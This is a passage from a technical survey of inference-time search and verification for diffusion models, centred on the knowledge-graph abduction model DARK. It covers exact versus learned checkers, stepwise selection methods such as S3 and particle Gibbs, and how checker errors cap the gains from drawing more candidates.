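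A language model can judge qualities that have no formal test, such as whether an explanation is interesting or easy to follow, but its approval isn't proof, and running it can add considerable time. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) measured this time for a fast image generator. Producing and judging four images took 1,108 milliseconds with a standard judge, which has to convert each finished image back into numbers. A scorer that read the generator's internal state directly cut the total to 565 milliseconds. Bucciarelli and colleagues point out that most studies count only the generator's calls and ignore the judge's computation.

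A database query is the natural exact check for a knowledge graph. HypoAgent uses queries to rank its candidates, and on DBpedia50 it averaged about three graph operations per case. Some of those operations ran several queries. This check finds every mismatch between a candidate and the recorded facts, but it can't account for facts missing from the graph.

Running a program is also a strict check, but only on the cases tested. A sorting program can pass every test and still fail on a list with repeated items if no test included one. Bai and colleagues describe execution as especially effective for code, although PRISM itself uses the Yes/No question to avoid external checkers. A half-written program usually won't run, but a finished function inside it often will. Someone has to write the tests, and the system needs a safe place to run untrusted code.

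Proof assistants such as Lean give the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. Unlike a set of tests, a completed proof covers all possible cases. Lean also accepts a placeholder, *sorry*, for a missing part of a proof, so it can check the rest of an unfinished argument. It cannot detect a formal statement that differs from what its author meant. Translating a problem into formal language takes work, and many problems have no useful translation. For DARK, a proof assistant would offer little beyond a database query. It could prove that Norway satisfies a description given certain facts, but it could not supply a fact that is missing from the graph.

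### Learned checks and exact search on an incomplete graph

The best reason to use DARK's approach is that the graph may be missing facts. When the graph lacks the fact that Norway is a monarchy, exact search gives "Nordic Council member state, and monarchy" a score of 0.67. A network might still list Norway because it learned other facts that go with monarchy, such as a royal residence or a head of state with the title of king. The description would then correctly score 1.

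DARK's training partly works against this. Its training pairs and reward both come from the training graph, so if that graph lacks the fact about Norway, the list of Nordic monarchies treated as correct during training also omits Norway. A network that learned perfectly from this training would reproduce the omission. It can do better than exact search only by generalising patterns beyond the answers it was trained to give.

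Networks do generalise in this way, but mostly when a single fact is missing. Gregucci and colleagues found that, for most complex query types in the standard FB15k-237 test questions, between 86.8% and 98.3% of the answers depended on only one missing fact. For example, one query asks which actors performed in a film that was shot in New York and released on Blu-ray. The answer Kirsten Dunst rests on three facts about *Spider-Man 2*, but the graph already contains two of them, so the system has to predict only the third.

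Accuracy drops sharply when answers depend on several missing facts. Brunink and colleagues tested five systems on a harder version of FB15k-237 that includes such answers. The systems' MRRs were between 40.6 and 46.7 on single-relation queries but between 4.4 and 5.2 on chains of two relations. DARK was not tested, but UltraQuery, which slightly outscored DARK on the standard version, fell from 40.6 to 4.5.

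Brunink and colleagues also compared these networks with a method that requires no training. For example, to guess where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located when the relevant facts are missing, the method replaces Judge with "any player" and counts the paths in the graph that lead to each place. Its MRR on single-relation queries was 31.5, well behind the networks, but on chains of three relations it reached 3.9, close to the best network's 4.0. On a graph of political events, where the test facts came later than the training facts, it beat three of the five networks on chains of two relations. A learned checker can therefore compensate for one missing fact, but there is little reason to trust it when a hypothesis depends on several.

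With this limited benefit, DARK loses a useful guarantee of exact search. If the recorded facts are true and the query contains no "not", every answer exact search returns is correct, and missing facts can only make the list incomplete. A network can also add false answers. For example, it might list Finland as a monarchy because Finland resembles its neighbours in many other ways. Exact search can also show which facts support each answer, and its results change as soon as a fact is added, whereas the network has no record of supporting facts and needs more training to take in a new one.

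A system could combine the two. Gregucci and colleagues built a hybrid solver that uses recorded facts where they exist and a network only for the missing ones. Brunink and colleagues found that the networks and the path-counting method returned largely different answers, and that combining them improved the results consistently. A hybrid checker for DARK could search the graph first and use the network only for observed entities that the search did not return. Gao and colleagues did not test either this kind of checker or exact search alone inside the loop. Either experiment should be fairly easy to run, since DARK's reinforcement learning already executes queries on the training graph.

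## How one candidate is chosen and partly kept

DARK selects the draft with the highest score and discards the others. It then copies only a few of that draft's tokens into the row, or more often none, and the next step starts from a new prediction.

### The sampling algorithm

The inputs are an observation, the number of denoising steps *T*, the reflection interval *k* and the number of candidates *p*. In the first version of the paper by Gao and colleagues, the procedure amounts to the following:

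1. Write the observed entities into the row and put a blank in every query position.
2. Count *t* down from *T* to 1, and carry out lines 3 to 7 for each value.
3. Run the network on the row to get $\tilde{X}^0$, its prediction for every blank.
4. If *t* is a multiple of *k*, draw *p* complete candidates from this prediction. If not, go straight to line 7.
5. Predict each candidate's conclusion and compute its Jaccard score against the observation.
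6. Replace $\tilde{X}^0$ with the candidate that has the highest score.
7. Fill each blank from $\tilde{X}^0$ with a probability that depends on the masking schedule, and leave the other blanks for later. Never change a filled position.
8. After the last step, return $\tilde{X}^0$ as the hypothesis.

Without lines 4 to 6, the algorithm is an ordinary masked diffusion sampler. At an ordinary step, $\tilde{X}^0$ is a table of probabilities, and line 7 draws a token from it for each blank it fills. At a reflection step, $\tilde{X}^0$ is a definite sequence, and line 7 copies tokens from it.

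A reflection step helps only if the drafts' scores differ. If *p* is 1, the two kinds of step fill blanks with the same probabilities, because a single draft is a random draw from the table. The same is true when all the drafts score 0, which may happen often at the start, when drafts are least coherent.

### One reflection step in full

Take an invented graph of six people, *a* to *f*, with these facts:

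| Fact | People |
|---|---|
| speaks Welsh | a, b, c, d |
| speaks Irish | a, b, e |
| works at the hospital | a, b, c, d, e |
| plays in the orchestra | a, b, f |
| lives in Cardiff | a, b, c, f |

The observation is {a, b, c}. The query "speaks Welsh and lives in Cardiff" fits it exactly, but the model hasn't found that query yet. After 48 of 64 steps, the row reads "speaks ___ and ___ ___", with a language, a relation and an entity still missing. The next step is a reflection step, in which the model drafts four candidates. Suppose the network predicts all their conclusions correctly.

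| Candidate | Conclusion | Shared with {a, b, c} | In either set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speaks Welsh and works at the hospital | a, b, c, d | 3 | 4 | 3/4 |
| speaks Welsh and plays in the orchestra | a, b | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| speaks Irish and works at the hospital | a, b, e | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| speaks Irish and plays in the hospital | nobody | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The top candidate wins with 3/4. The sampler now considers the three blanks one at a time. With a linear masking schedule and 16 steps left, it fills each blank with probability 1/16, independently of the others. The possible results are:

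| Tokens copied from the winner | Chance | Best score still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 1 |
| "Welsh" only | 5.5% | 1 |
| "works at" only | 5.5% | 3/4 |
| "the hospital" only | 5.5% | 3/4 |
| Two or three tokens | 1.1% | 3/4 |

Usually the step changes nothing, despite the drafting and checking. If it copies "Welsh", an exact match is still possible and the model has one fewer blank to fill. If it copies "works at" or "the hospital", the final query can score at most 3/4, because DARK cannot turn a filled position back into a blank.

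The check gives the whole draft one score, so it can't distinguish the good token from the two bad ones, and chance determines which of them enters the row.

### How much of the winner survives

Gao and colleagues do not state their masking schedule, so the figures here are derived by assuming the simple linear one, which fills each blank with probability 1/*t* when *t* steps are left. The sampler is then equally likely to fill a given position at any of the *T* steps. A query of 12 tokens spread over 64 steps therefore gains about 0.19 tokens per step on average, and gains none at 83% of the steps. With reflection at every step and four candidates each time, DARK would check 256 drafts, but only about 11 of the 64 chosen drafts would contribute a token. Because the choice of blanks doesn't depend on the tokens, a sampler could pick the blanks first and skip the check whenever it picked none,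 without changing the quality of the output.

Longer intervals weaken the selection because only one step in *k* copies from a checked winner. On average, 1/*k* of the tokens come from a winner, or three out of twelve at *k* = 4. The other nine come directly from the network's predictions, although those predictions are conditioned on the three copied tokens.

To see how much accuracy this loses for a single token, suppose a position has two equally likely options and any draft with the right one outscores any draft with the wrong one. An ordinary step picks the right option half the time. A reflection step with four drafts picks it 94% of the time, since it fails only when all four drafts have the wrong one. At *k* = 4, the average over the two kinds of step is 61%. Accuracy should be higher on real queries, because once the sampler has fixed a few informative tokens, the rest are often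 easy to predict.

DARK may also return a query that it has not checked, because the last step (*t* = 1) is never a multiple of *k* when *k* is more than 1. If no blanks remain after the last reflection step, the returned query is the draft that won there. For a 12-token query, the chance of this is $(1-\frac{k-1}{64})^{12}$, which is 83% at *k* = 2, 56% at *k* = 4, 25% at *k* = 8 and 4% at *k* = 16. Otherwise, the network fills at least one position after the last check. It may well fill it with the same token as the winning draft had, but DARK does not check this.

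The algorithm also doesn't save good drafts. If a candidate scores a perfect 1 with 40 steps left, the sampler copies at most a token or two and discards the rest, and the final query can turn out worse. An easy fix would be to store the best draft so far and return it if the final one scores lower. With an exact checker this could only help, but it is riskier with a learned one, because the highest of 256 imperfect scores is quite likely to be wrong.

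### Taking the top score or drawing by weight

A sampler doesn't have to take the top candidate. It could draw one at random and give better candidates better odds. The usual rule gives a candidate with score *f* a weight of $e^{\tau f}$, where $\tau$ sets how much the score matters. For the four candidates above, the chances of selection are:

| Score | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | Top score only |
|---|---|---|---|
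| 3/4 | 32% | 66% | 100% |
| 2/3 | 29% | 29% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 0 | 15% | 0.04% | 0% |

The exponential comes from a particular goal. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model produces the finished answer *x* when left alone. The goal is to sample from

$$\tilde{p}(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\tau f(x)}$$

This is the distribution with the highest average score after subtracting $1/\tau$ times its KL divergence from *p*. The factor *p*(*x*) gives more weight to answers that the model finds plausible, and the exponential gives more weight to answers that pass the check. Suppose one query has a probability of 0.9 under the model and scores 0.5, and another has a probability of 0.1 and scores 1. The second query comes up 15% of the time at $\tau$ = 1 and 58% of the time at $\tau$ = 5. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided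 Generation*, treat best-of-N and several stepwise methods as different ways of approximating this distribution.

To reach the target step by step, a sampler has to judge rows that still have blanks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, do this with a *soft value*:

$$v_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\tau f(x_0)} \mid x_t\right]$$

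Here $x_t$ is the row with *t* steps left, $x_0$ is a finished answer, and the average is over all the ways the model might finish the row. If half the completions score 1 and half score 0, the soft value is 0.62 at $\tau$ = 1 and 0.93 at $\tau$ = 10. A stronger preference for high scores makes a row's value depend more on its best completions.

An ideal sampler would multiply the model's probability for each step by the exponential of the change in value:

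$$\tilde{p}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; e^{\tau\,(v_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) - v_t(x_t))}$$

Multiplying these factors over a whole run cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves $e^{\tau f(x_0)}$ times a constant, which is the weight in the target. If the values are correct, the stepwise rule therefore gives the right distribution over finished answers.

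Soft value-based decoding approximates this rule. At each step, it draws *M* possible next rows from the model, estimates the soft value of each, and picks one by weight. It estimates the value either with a network trained on finished samples or by making a quick guess at the finished answer and scoring that guess directly. The quick guess resembles DARK's check, but soft value-based decoding keeps the whole row it selects, including blanks, whereas DARK selects a complete draft and keeps a fraction of it.

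Soft value-based decoding would need far fewer steps if applied to DARK's setting. With a 12-token query over 64 steps, about five in six of the possible next rows would be identical to the current one, leaving few distinct candidates to choose from.

Li and colleagues recommend setting $1/\tau$ to zero, which turns the weighted draw into a choice of the top score, and they used this setting in their main experiments. In one of these experiments, the task was to design DNA sequences that switch genes on, using a masked diffusion model and a network that predicts the sequences' activity. The median predicted activity was 0.12 without selection, 1.81 with best-of-N at a similar computing time, and 5.35 with stepwise selection. For a type of RNA sequence, the figures were 0.41, 0.91 and 1.21. On the aesthetic quality of images, stepwise selection barely beat best-of-N, with 6.14 against 6.11.

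These results are decent evidence that choosing the top candidate at each step can beat best-of-N, a comparison nobody has published for DARK. But the same predictor both selected and graded the sequences, so part of the gain may come from sequences that score well because of its errors.

Always taking the top score reduces variety. Suppose that two types of draft are equally likely, and one scores 3/4 and the other 2/3. With four drafts, the lower-scoring type is chosen only if all four are of that type, which happens 6% of the time. With sixteen drafts the chance is 0.0015%, so a score difference of one-twelfth almost eliminates a type that makes up half of the model's drafts. The target distribution at $\tau$ = 1 would still give the lower-scoring type a probability of 48%.

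This matters more for abduction than for arithmetic. Several different queries can explain the same observation, and when the graph is incomplete, a small gap between two scores may reflect a missing fact. A user who runs DARK ten times to collect alternatives would get a narrower range of queries than the model can produce. But a user who wants one answer and trusts the checker has little reason to use a weighted draw, which sometimes picks a candidate known to be worse.

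### Keeping several rows at once

Another way to preserve alternatives is to work on more than one row, as *S^3* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) does for language models. *S^3* starts from a limit on best-of-N. Under mild assumptions, the expected best score among *K* independent samples exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Going from 8 samples to 64 raises this limit only from 2.0 to 2.9 standard deviations. The same limit applies to DARK's drafts at a single reflection step, so a method gains more by changing the distribution it samples from next than by drawing many more samples from the same one.

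With its default settings, S3 keeps four partly blank rows and repeats these operations:

1. Continue each row in two different ways, which gives eight new rows.
2. Complete each new row provisionally, with the most probable token in every blank.
3. Score the completed text from 0 to 1 with an automatic checker. Bilal and colleagues call this a look-ahead score.
4. Give each row a weight of $e^{\lambda s}$, where *s* is the score and $\lambda$ is 1.
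5. Draw four rows from the eight by weight. Good rows can appear more than once, and the provisional tokens become blanks again.

When no blanks remain, S3 takes a majority vote among the four answers and breaks ties by choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

The drawing in line 5, called resampling, assigns each row an expected number of copies. If one row scores 1 and the other seven score 0, the good row should get 1.12 copies on average and each bad row 0.41. A randomised rounding procedure turns these into whole numbers that add up to four, so the good row gets one or two copies and two or three of the bad rows are kept. Bilal and colleagues keep this step random. They argue that strictly selecting the top rows makes the search converge on nearly identical candidates.

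As the example suggests, the selection favors better rows only weakly. With $\lambda$ = 1, a perfect row gets at most 2.7 times the weight of a worthless one. The main results also use only two rounds of selection, because Bilal and colleagues define the number of rounds as the output length (128 tokens) divided by the block length (64).

S3 also departs from the ideal rule by weighting each row by its current score instead of the *change* in value, as its creators acknowledge. The intermediate scores therefore don't cancel, and a row that scores 0.8 in every round is rewarded for that 0.8 each time. More rounds make selection stronger, even if $\lambda$ stays the same.

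The experiments used the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA and four benchmarks: GSM8K (school math word problems), MATH-500 (harder competition problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table includes two partial versions of the method. "Checker only" draws eight independent answers and picks one by its score. "Search only" grows and prunes the set of rows but leaves out the weights.

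| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 68.16 | 25.60 | 76.11 | 46.49 |
| Best-of-8 | 69.56 | 28.20 | 79.30 | 49.36 |
| Checker only | 69.54 | 26.40 | 76.30 | 48.10 |
| Search only | 69.69 | 26.20 | 76.71 | 46.49 |
| S3 | 70.21 | 30.20 | 77.86 | 49.57 |

S3 beat a single answer on all four tests, but any lead it had over best-of-8 was small: ten problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and about two questions out of 817 on TruthfulQA. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the reported accuracies have no error bars. S3 took only about 2% longer than best-of-8 on MATH-500, so the comparison was fair on computing time.

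Best-of-8 here means a majority vote among eight answers, without the checker. The "checker only" row therefore compares the checker's choice among eight finished answers with a majority vote, and the vote did at least as well on every test. On MATH-500, S3 did better than either half of the method alone, which Bilal and colleagues take as evidence that both halves are needed. They may be right, but S3 also ends with a vote that the checker-only version lacks, which could explain part of the difference between them.

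### A checker that can reward empty text

The checker in S3 is a formula that Bilal and colleagues wrote by hand. It needs no answer key and no extra model, and it runs in a negligible amount of time. For MATH-500 it combines five scores:

| Component | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.25 | Words such as "step" and "therefore", and a clearly marked answer |
| Arithmetic | 0.20 | Every simple equation in the text is correct |
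| Reachability | 0.25 | The final answer also appears earlier in the text |
| Confidence | 0.10 | The model gives its own tokens high probability |
| Non-degeneracy | 0.20 | The text is long enough and doesn't repeat itself |

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses, noting that "step step therefore" followed by a boxed 42 scores well on structure despite being meaningless. It would lose marks elsewhere for being so short, but longer nonsense would not. Nonsense with three of the right keywords, varied wording, no equations, and a stray 42 before the boxed answer gets full marks for structure, reachability and non-degeneracy. It also gets half marks for arithmetic, because the formula treats the absence of equations as neutral. The total is 0.80 before confidence. A flawless solution with correct equations gets 0.90, which at $\lambda$ = 1 gives it only about 11% more weight than the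 nonsense. A solution that sets up the wrong equations but solves them correctly also gets 0.90.

For multiple-choice questions, the formula drops the arithmetic and reachability scores. Its largest component rewards an answer that names a letter, includes words such as "because", mentions the chosen letter at least as often as any other, and is at least 30 characters long. A wrong answer can meet all four criteria, which probably explains why S3 scored lower than best-of-8 on ARC-Challenge.

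Bilal and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to large blocks, which make the look-ahead less reliable. However, S3 led at block lengths of 2, 4 and 16 and trailed at 8, 32 and 64, so the results only partly fit this explanation. On TruthfulQA, which uses the same formula as ARC-Challenge, S3 and best-of-8 scored nearly the same, so the vote may account for most of that gain.

### Running the search again from a finished answer

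S3 is a sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filtering, method, in which each row is a "particle". These methods go through the denoising steps once, so the search cannot recover if every surviving row has the same wrong token. Repeated copying makes this likely because after enough rounds all the survivors may descend from a single early row.

Particle Gibbs sampling gets around this by making several passes. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, apply it to diffusion language models. The method first generates one answer in the ordinary way and records the whole run, from the row of blanks to the finished text. This record is the *reference*. Each pass with *k* particles then goes as follows:

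1. Start *k* − 1 new rows with every position blank. The reference is the remaining particle.
2. At each step, advance the new rows with the model and move the reference along its record.
3. Weight all *k* rows by the change in their estimated scores, as the exact rule requires.
4. Redraw the *k* − 1 new rows from all *k* by weight. The reference stays in place however badly it scores.
5. At the end, draw one of the *k* finished runs by weight and make it the next reference.

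In line 4, a new row can become a copy of the reference partway through and then continue differently, so a pass can keep the first half of a good answer and replace the second half. Other rows never copy the reference and can avoid its mistakes from the beginning.

In the example with the six people, suppose the reference is a run that fixed "works at" and finished with a score of 3/4. If a new row reaches "speaks Welsh and lives in Cardiff", it scores 1, and at $\tau$ = 10 it is 12 times as likely as the old reference to be chosen as the next reference. Remasking would instead repair the existing row by blanking out the bad token.

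Unlike S3, the method guarantees that results approach the target distribution as the number of passes grows, provided there are at least two particles. But the proof requires exact scores for partly blank rows, which would take infinitely many completions of each row. Dang and colleagues found that a single likely completion made the best use of computation.

The test used LLaDA to solve GSM8K problems and a separate 7-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning steps. With 16 particles in total, a single pass of sequential Monte Carlo solved 92.3% of the problems and particle Gibbs solved 93.3%. Across the budgets tested, particle Gibbs led by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 8 to 12 problems out of 1,319.

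A second version starts from the model's most confident answer and runs further passes only if the grader scores that answer below a threshold. It reached 90.1% with an average of 2.9 particles, while the single pass needed four to reach 88.6%. Some of that reduction surely comes from stopping early on easy problems, which other methods could also do. Dang and colleagues did not test the single pass with the same stopping rule.

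Dang and colleagues also report the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of particles when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For the four candidates with scores from 3/4 to 0, it is 3.8 at $\tau$ = 1 and 1.9 at $\tau$ = 10. In runs with eight particles, the effective sample size rose from 5.6 after the first pass to 7.8 after the eighth, which Dang and colleagues read as a sign of convergence. Li and colleagues point out that a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the samples differ. Eight copies of one answer, for example, would have equal weights and therefore an effective sample size of 8.

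With few particles, stepwise selection can do worse than best-of-N. In another experiment by Dang and colleagues, a smaller diffusion model wrote short texts, and a classifier judged whether each was grammatical. The methods estimated an unfinished text's score from random completions or likely ones, and particle Gibbs made only one pass after the initial reference.

| Texts judged grammatical (%) | 4 particles | 16 particles | 64 particles |
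|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 71.3 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, random completions | 48.4 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, likely completions | 66.6 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Particle Gibbs, random completions | 29.8 | 80.0 | 89.4 |
| Particle Gibbs, likely completions | 37.3 | 88.0 | 96.8 |

Best-of-N clearly beat the stepwise methods at four particles, and they never matched it when they used random completions. A random completion is a noisy estimate of how good a row will turn out, so the search often copies a row that got a lucky completion and drops a better one. Particle Gibbs is hurt most at small sizes because the reference takes up one of the four places.

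DARK also uses four candidates and random completions, so these figures are a reason for caution. It is less exposed to this kind of noise in one respect, because it copies tokens from the draft that scored well, whereas sequential Monte Carlo discards the scored completion and keeps only the row it was completed from. Some of the tokens behind a lucky draft's high score can therefore end up in the query, but most do not, because DARK copies only about 0.19 tokens per step.

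## What happens when the checker makes mistakes

The simplest kind of checker passes or fails each draft. Let *q* again be the chance that a draft is right. If a right draft passes with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, the chance that a passing draft is right is

$$\frac{qt}{qt+(1-q)f}$$

If 10% of drafts are right (*q* = 0.1) and the checker passes 90% of right drafts (*t* = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.1), then out of 1,000 drafts it passes 90 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. A draft that passes therefore has only a 50% chance of being right, even though the checker judges 90% of drafts correctly.

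More drafts cannot raise this figure, because every passing draft has the same 50% chance. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact success rate for a system that generates *N* independent drafts and returns a random one of those that pass:

$$S_N = \frac{qt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = qt+(1-q)f$$

Here *s* is the chance that a single draft passes, so the part in brackets is the chance that at least one does.

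| Drafts | At least one is right | The system returns a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 34% | 27% |
| 16 | 81% | 48% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

With 64 drafts, at least one is almost certainly right, but the system still returns a wrong one half the time. Improving the checker to pass fewer wrong drafts would help most. Cutting *f* to 0.01 raises the ceiling to 91%, while increasing *t* to 1 raises it only to 53%.

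The ceiling applies to drafts made from the same row, but in DARK *q* changes as the row fills up. If the tokens so far are correct and *q* has risen to 0.64, 94% of the drafts that pass the same checker are correct. If the row contains a token that no correct query could contain, *q* is zero and every draft that passes is wrong.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Researchers found this limit in code generation before anyone built DARK. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether a weak language model could match a strong one by rewriting a program until it passed its tests, as many researchers hoped. The study used two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with their original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find out which passing programs worked.

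The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Several models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. The *f* in the formula is the share of *wrong* programs that pass, and the two rates can move in opposite directions. Iyengar measured *f* for 17 models on HumanEval and found that it rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but it measures a different rate, and the two results can both be true. Suppose a weak model has *q* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.02, a strong one has *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, and every right program passes. The strong model's mistakes are much harder to catch, but 97% of its passing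 programs are right, compared with 85% for the weak model.

Extra attempts can do harm when wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed the checker, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts.

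The reason is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half the problems are easy (*q* = 0.5) and half are hard (*q* = 0.01), with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 as before. After one attempt, 75% of the passing answers are right, because most of them are answers to easy problems. With unlimited attempts, every problem eventually gets a passing answer, but only 49% of those answers are right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the average score per problem is 0.155 with a single attempt and −0.017 with unlimited attempts.

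### The luckiest error

DARK's checker gives each draft a graded score, and DARK picks the draft with the highest. Each score is the draft's true score plus some error, so the winning draft's score is probably too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

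*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit on the average overestimate, using the same formula that limits best-of-N, $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where *K* is the number of candidates and *s* is here the typical size of errors that average zero. For *s* = 0.1, the limit is 0.17 with four candidates and 0.33 with 256. An overrated winner can still be the best choice, because the other leading candidates may be overrated too.

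Whether more candidates help depends on the drafts with the very highest scores. Iyengar proves that, as the number of drafts grows, the accuracy of the top choice approaches the share of right drafts at the top of the score range. If that share is lower than it is slightly further down, adding drafts eventually makes the choice worse. For example, suppose the checker gives three possible scores:

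| Score | Share of all drafts | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 40% |
| Medium | 10% | 80% |
| Low | 89% | 2% |

The chance that the top-scoring draft is right first rises and then falls:

| Drafts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice is right | 10% | 29% | 62% | 67% | 61% | 43% |

The winner among 16 or 32 drafts usually has a medium score, which is a good sign. With hundreds of drafts, at least one almost always gets a high score, which is a worse sign. DARK compares only four drafts at a time, so it is less prone to this problem than a version that stored the best of all 256.

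The size of the rare, extreme errors also matters. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated selection among up to 512 candidates whose true quality lay within fixed limits. Adding candidates never lowered the quality of the one selected when errors followed a bell curve, or when large errors were moderately more common than that. With the heaviest-tailed errors, where extreme values are far more common still, quality rose and then fell. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent of true quality, large errors are rare enough, and true quality has no upper limit, then demanding ever higher scores yields ever higher quality.

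A Jaccard score can't exceed 1, which limits how much DARK can overrate a draft. But with enough drafts, several will tie at a predicted score of 1, and the chance of picking a correct one is then just the share of tied drafts that are correct. A pass-or-fail checker has the same limit when several drafts pass.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

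$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Δ is the true difference in quality between right and wrong candidates, and σ is the typical size of the checker's errors. The limit is 2.6 candidates when Δ = σ, 8.4 when Δ = 2σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ. These values show how much a better checker can help, but they shouldn't be taken literally. The formula assumes one right candidate however large the pool, while in practice larger pools tend to contain more. The limit marks roughly where the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the right one, but choosing by score can still beat choosing at random beyond this limit. With 16 candidates and Δ = σ, the right one gets the top score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

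The experiments are more worrying than the formula. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions using beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. When the score was the model's own confidence in its text, going from no selection to 16 candidates per step changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 percentage points. With a separately trained checker, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. The standard errors were as large as 3.7 points, so chance may explain part of the losses. But bell-curve scoring errors of equal size would not produce losses, which suggests that the models gave high confidence to particular kinds of wrong answer.

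### When the generator and the checker share a mistake

In DARK, the same false belief can lead the network to write a bad draft and then score it too highly. Suppose the observation is Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and the network has wrongly learned that Finland is a monarchy. It drafts "Nordic Council member state, and monarchy", which seems to fit all four countries. When it predicts the answers to that query, it lists the same four, so the draft scores 1 instead of its true score of 3/4. Hiding the observation during the check does not correct the false belief.

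For DARK, the relevant *f* is therefore the rate at which the network accepts its *own* mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) compared how readily models accept their own mistakes and those of other models, using questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for lenient checkers and for errors that fool everyone, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. In the example at the start of this section, multiplying the odds by these amounts would raise *f* from 0.1 to between 0.20 and 0.49. If *t* stayed the same, the ceiling would fall from 50% to between 33% and 17%.

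The bias may have more to do with plausibility than authorship. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) showed a model wrong answers it had not written. The model changed the answer in 75% of cases when it was hard to distinguish from a right one, and in 99% when it was unrelated to the question. A model's own mistakes are, almost by definition, plausible to it, so relabelling a draft as someone else's work would achieve little.

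In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. They define a checker's *gain* as the share of passing answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For *q* = 0.1, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the gain is 40 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from the same model family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers.

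Besides shared mistakes, self-checking during generation may also explain this. The two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, already seem to check themselves while solving a problem, judging by phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, so a second check has fewer mistakes left to find. But Lu and colleagues also found, across pairs of different models, that a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

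In their results by subject, checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles and less in tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. This is a problem for DARK, whose network has to know which countries are monarchies both to draft the query and to check it. With exact search, the task is more like mathematics or a logic puzzle, because looking up a query's answers is much easier than finding the query.

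A second network would reduce the problem but probably not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In DARK, a second network trained on the same incomplete graph could easily learn the same false pattern.

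### How mistakes build up over many steps

If a process makes 64 independent choices and each has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is $0.99^{64}$, or about 0.53. For all 64 to succeed 90% of the time, each would need about a 99.84% chance of succeeding.

This calculation is too pessimistic for DARK in one respect, because most of its 64 steps don't choose a final token and so can't choose a wrong one. A 12-token query involves only 12 choices that could go wrong, so the chance of getting them all right is $0.99^{12}$, or about 0.89.

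The choices aren't independent either, because the same network checks a whole draft each time. Some observations will be easy for that network at every step, and others will be hard at every step. If each choice is perfectly safe for half the observations and 98% safe for the other half, the average is still 99%, but all 64 choices succeed 64% of the time instead of 53%.

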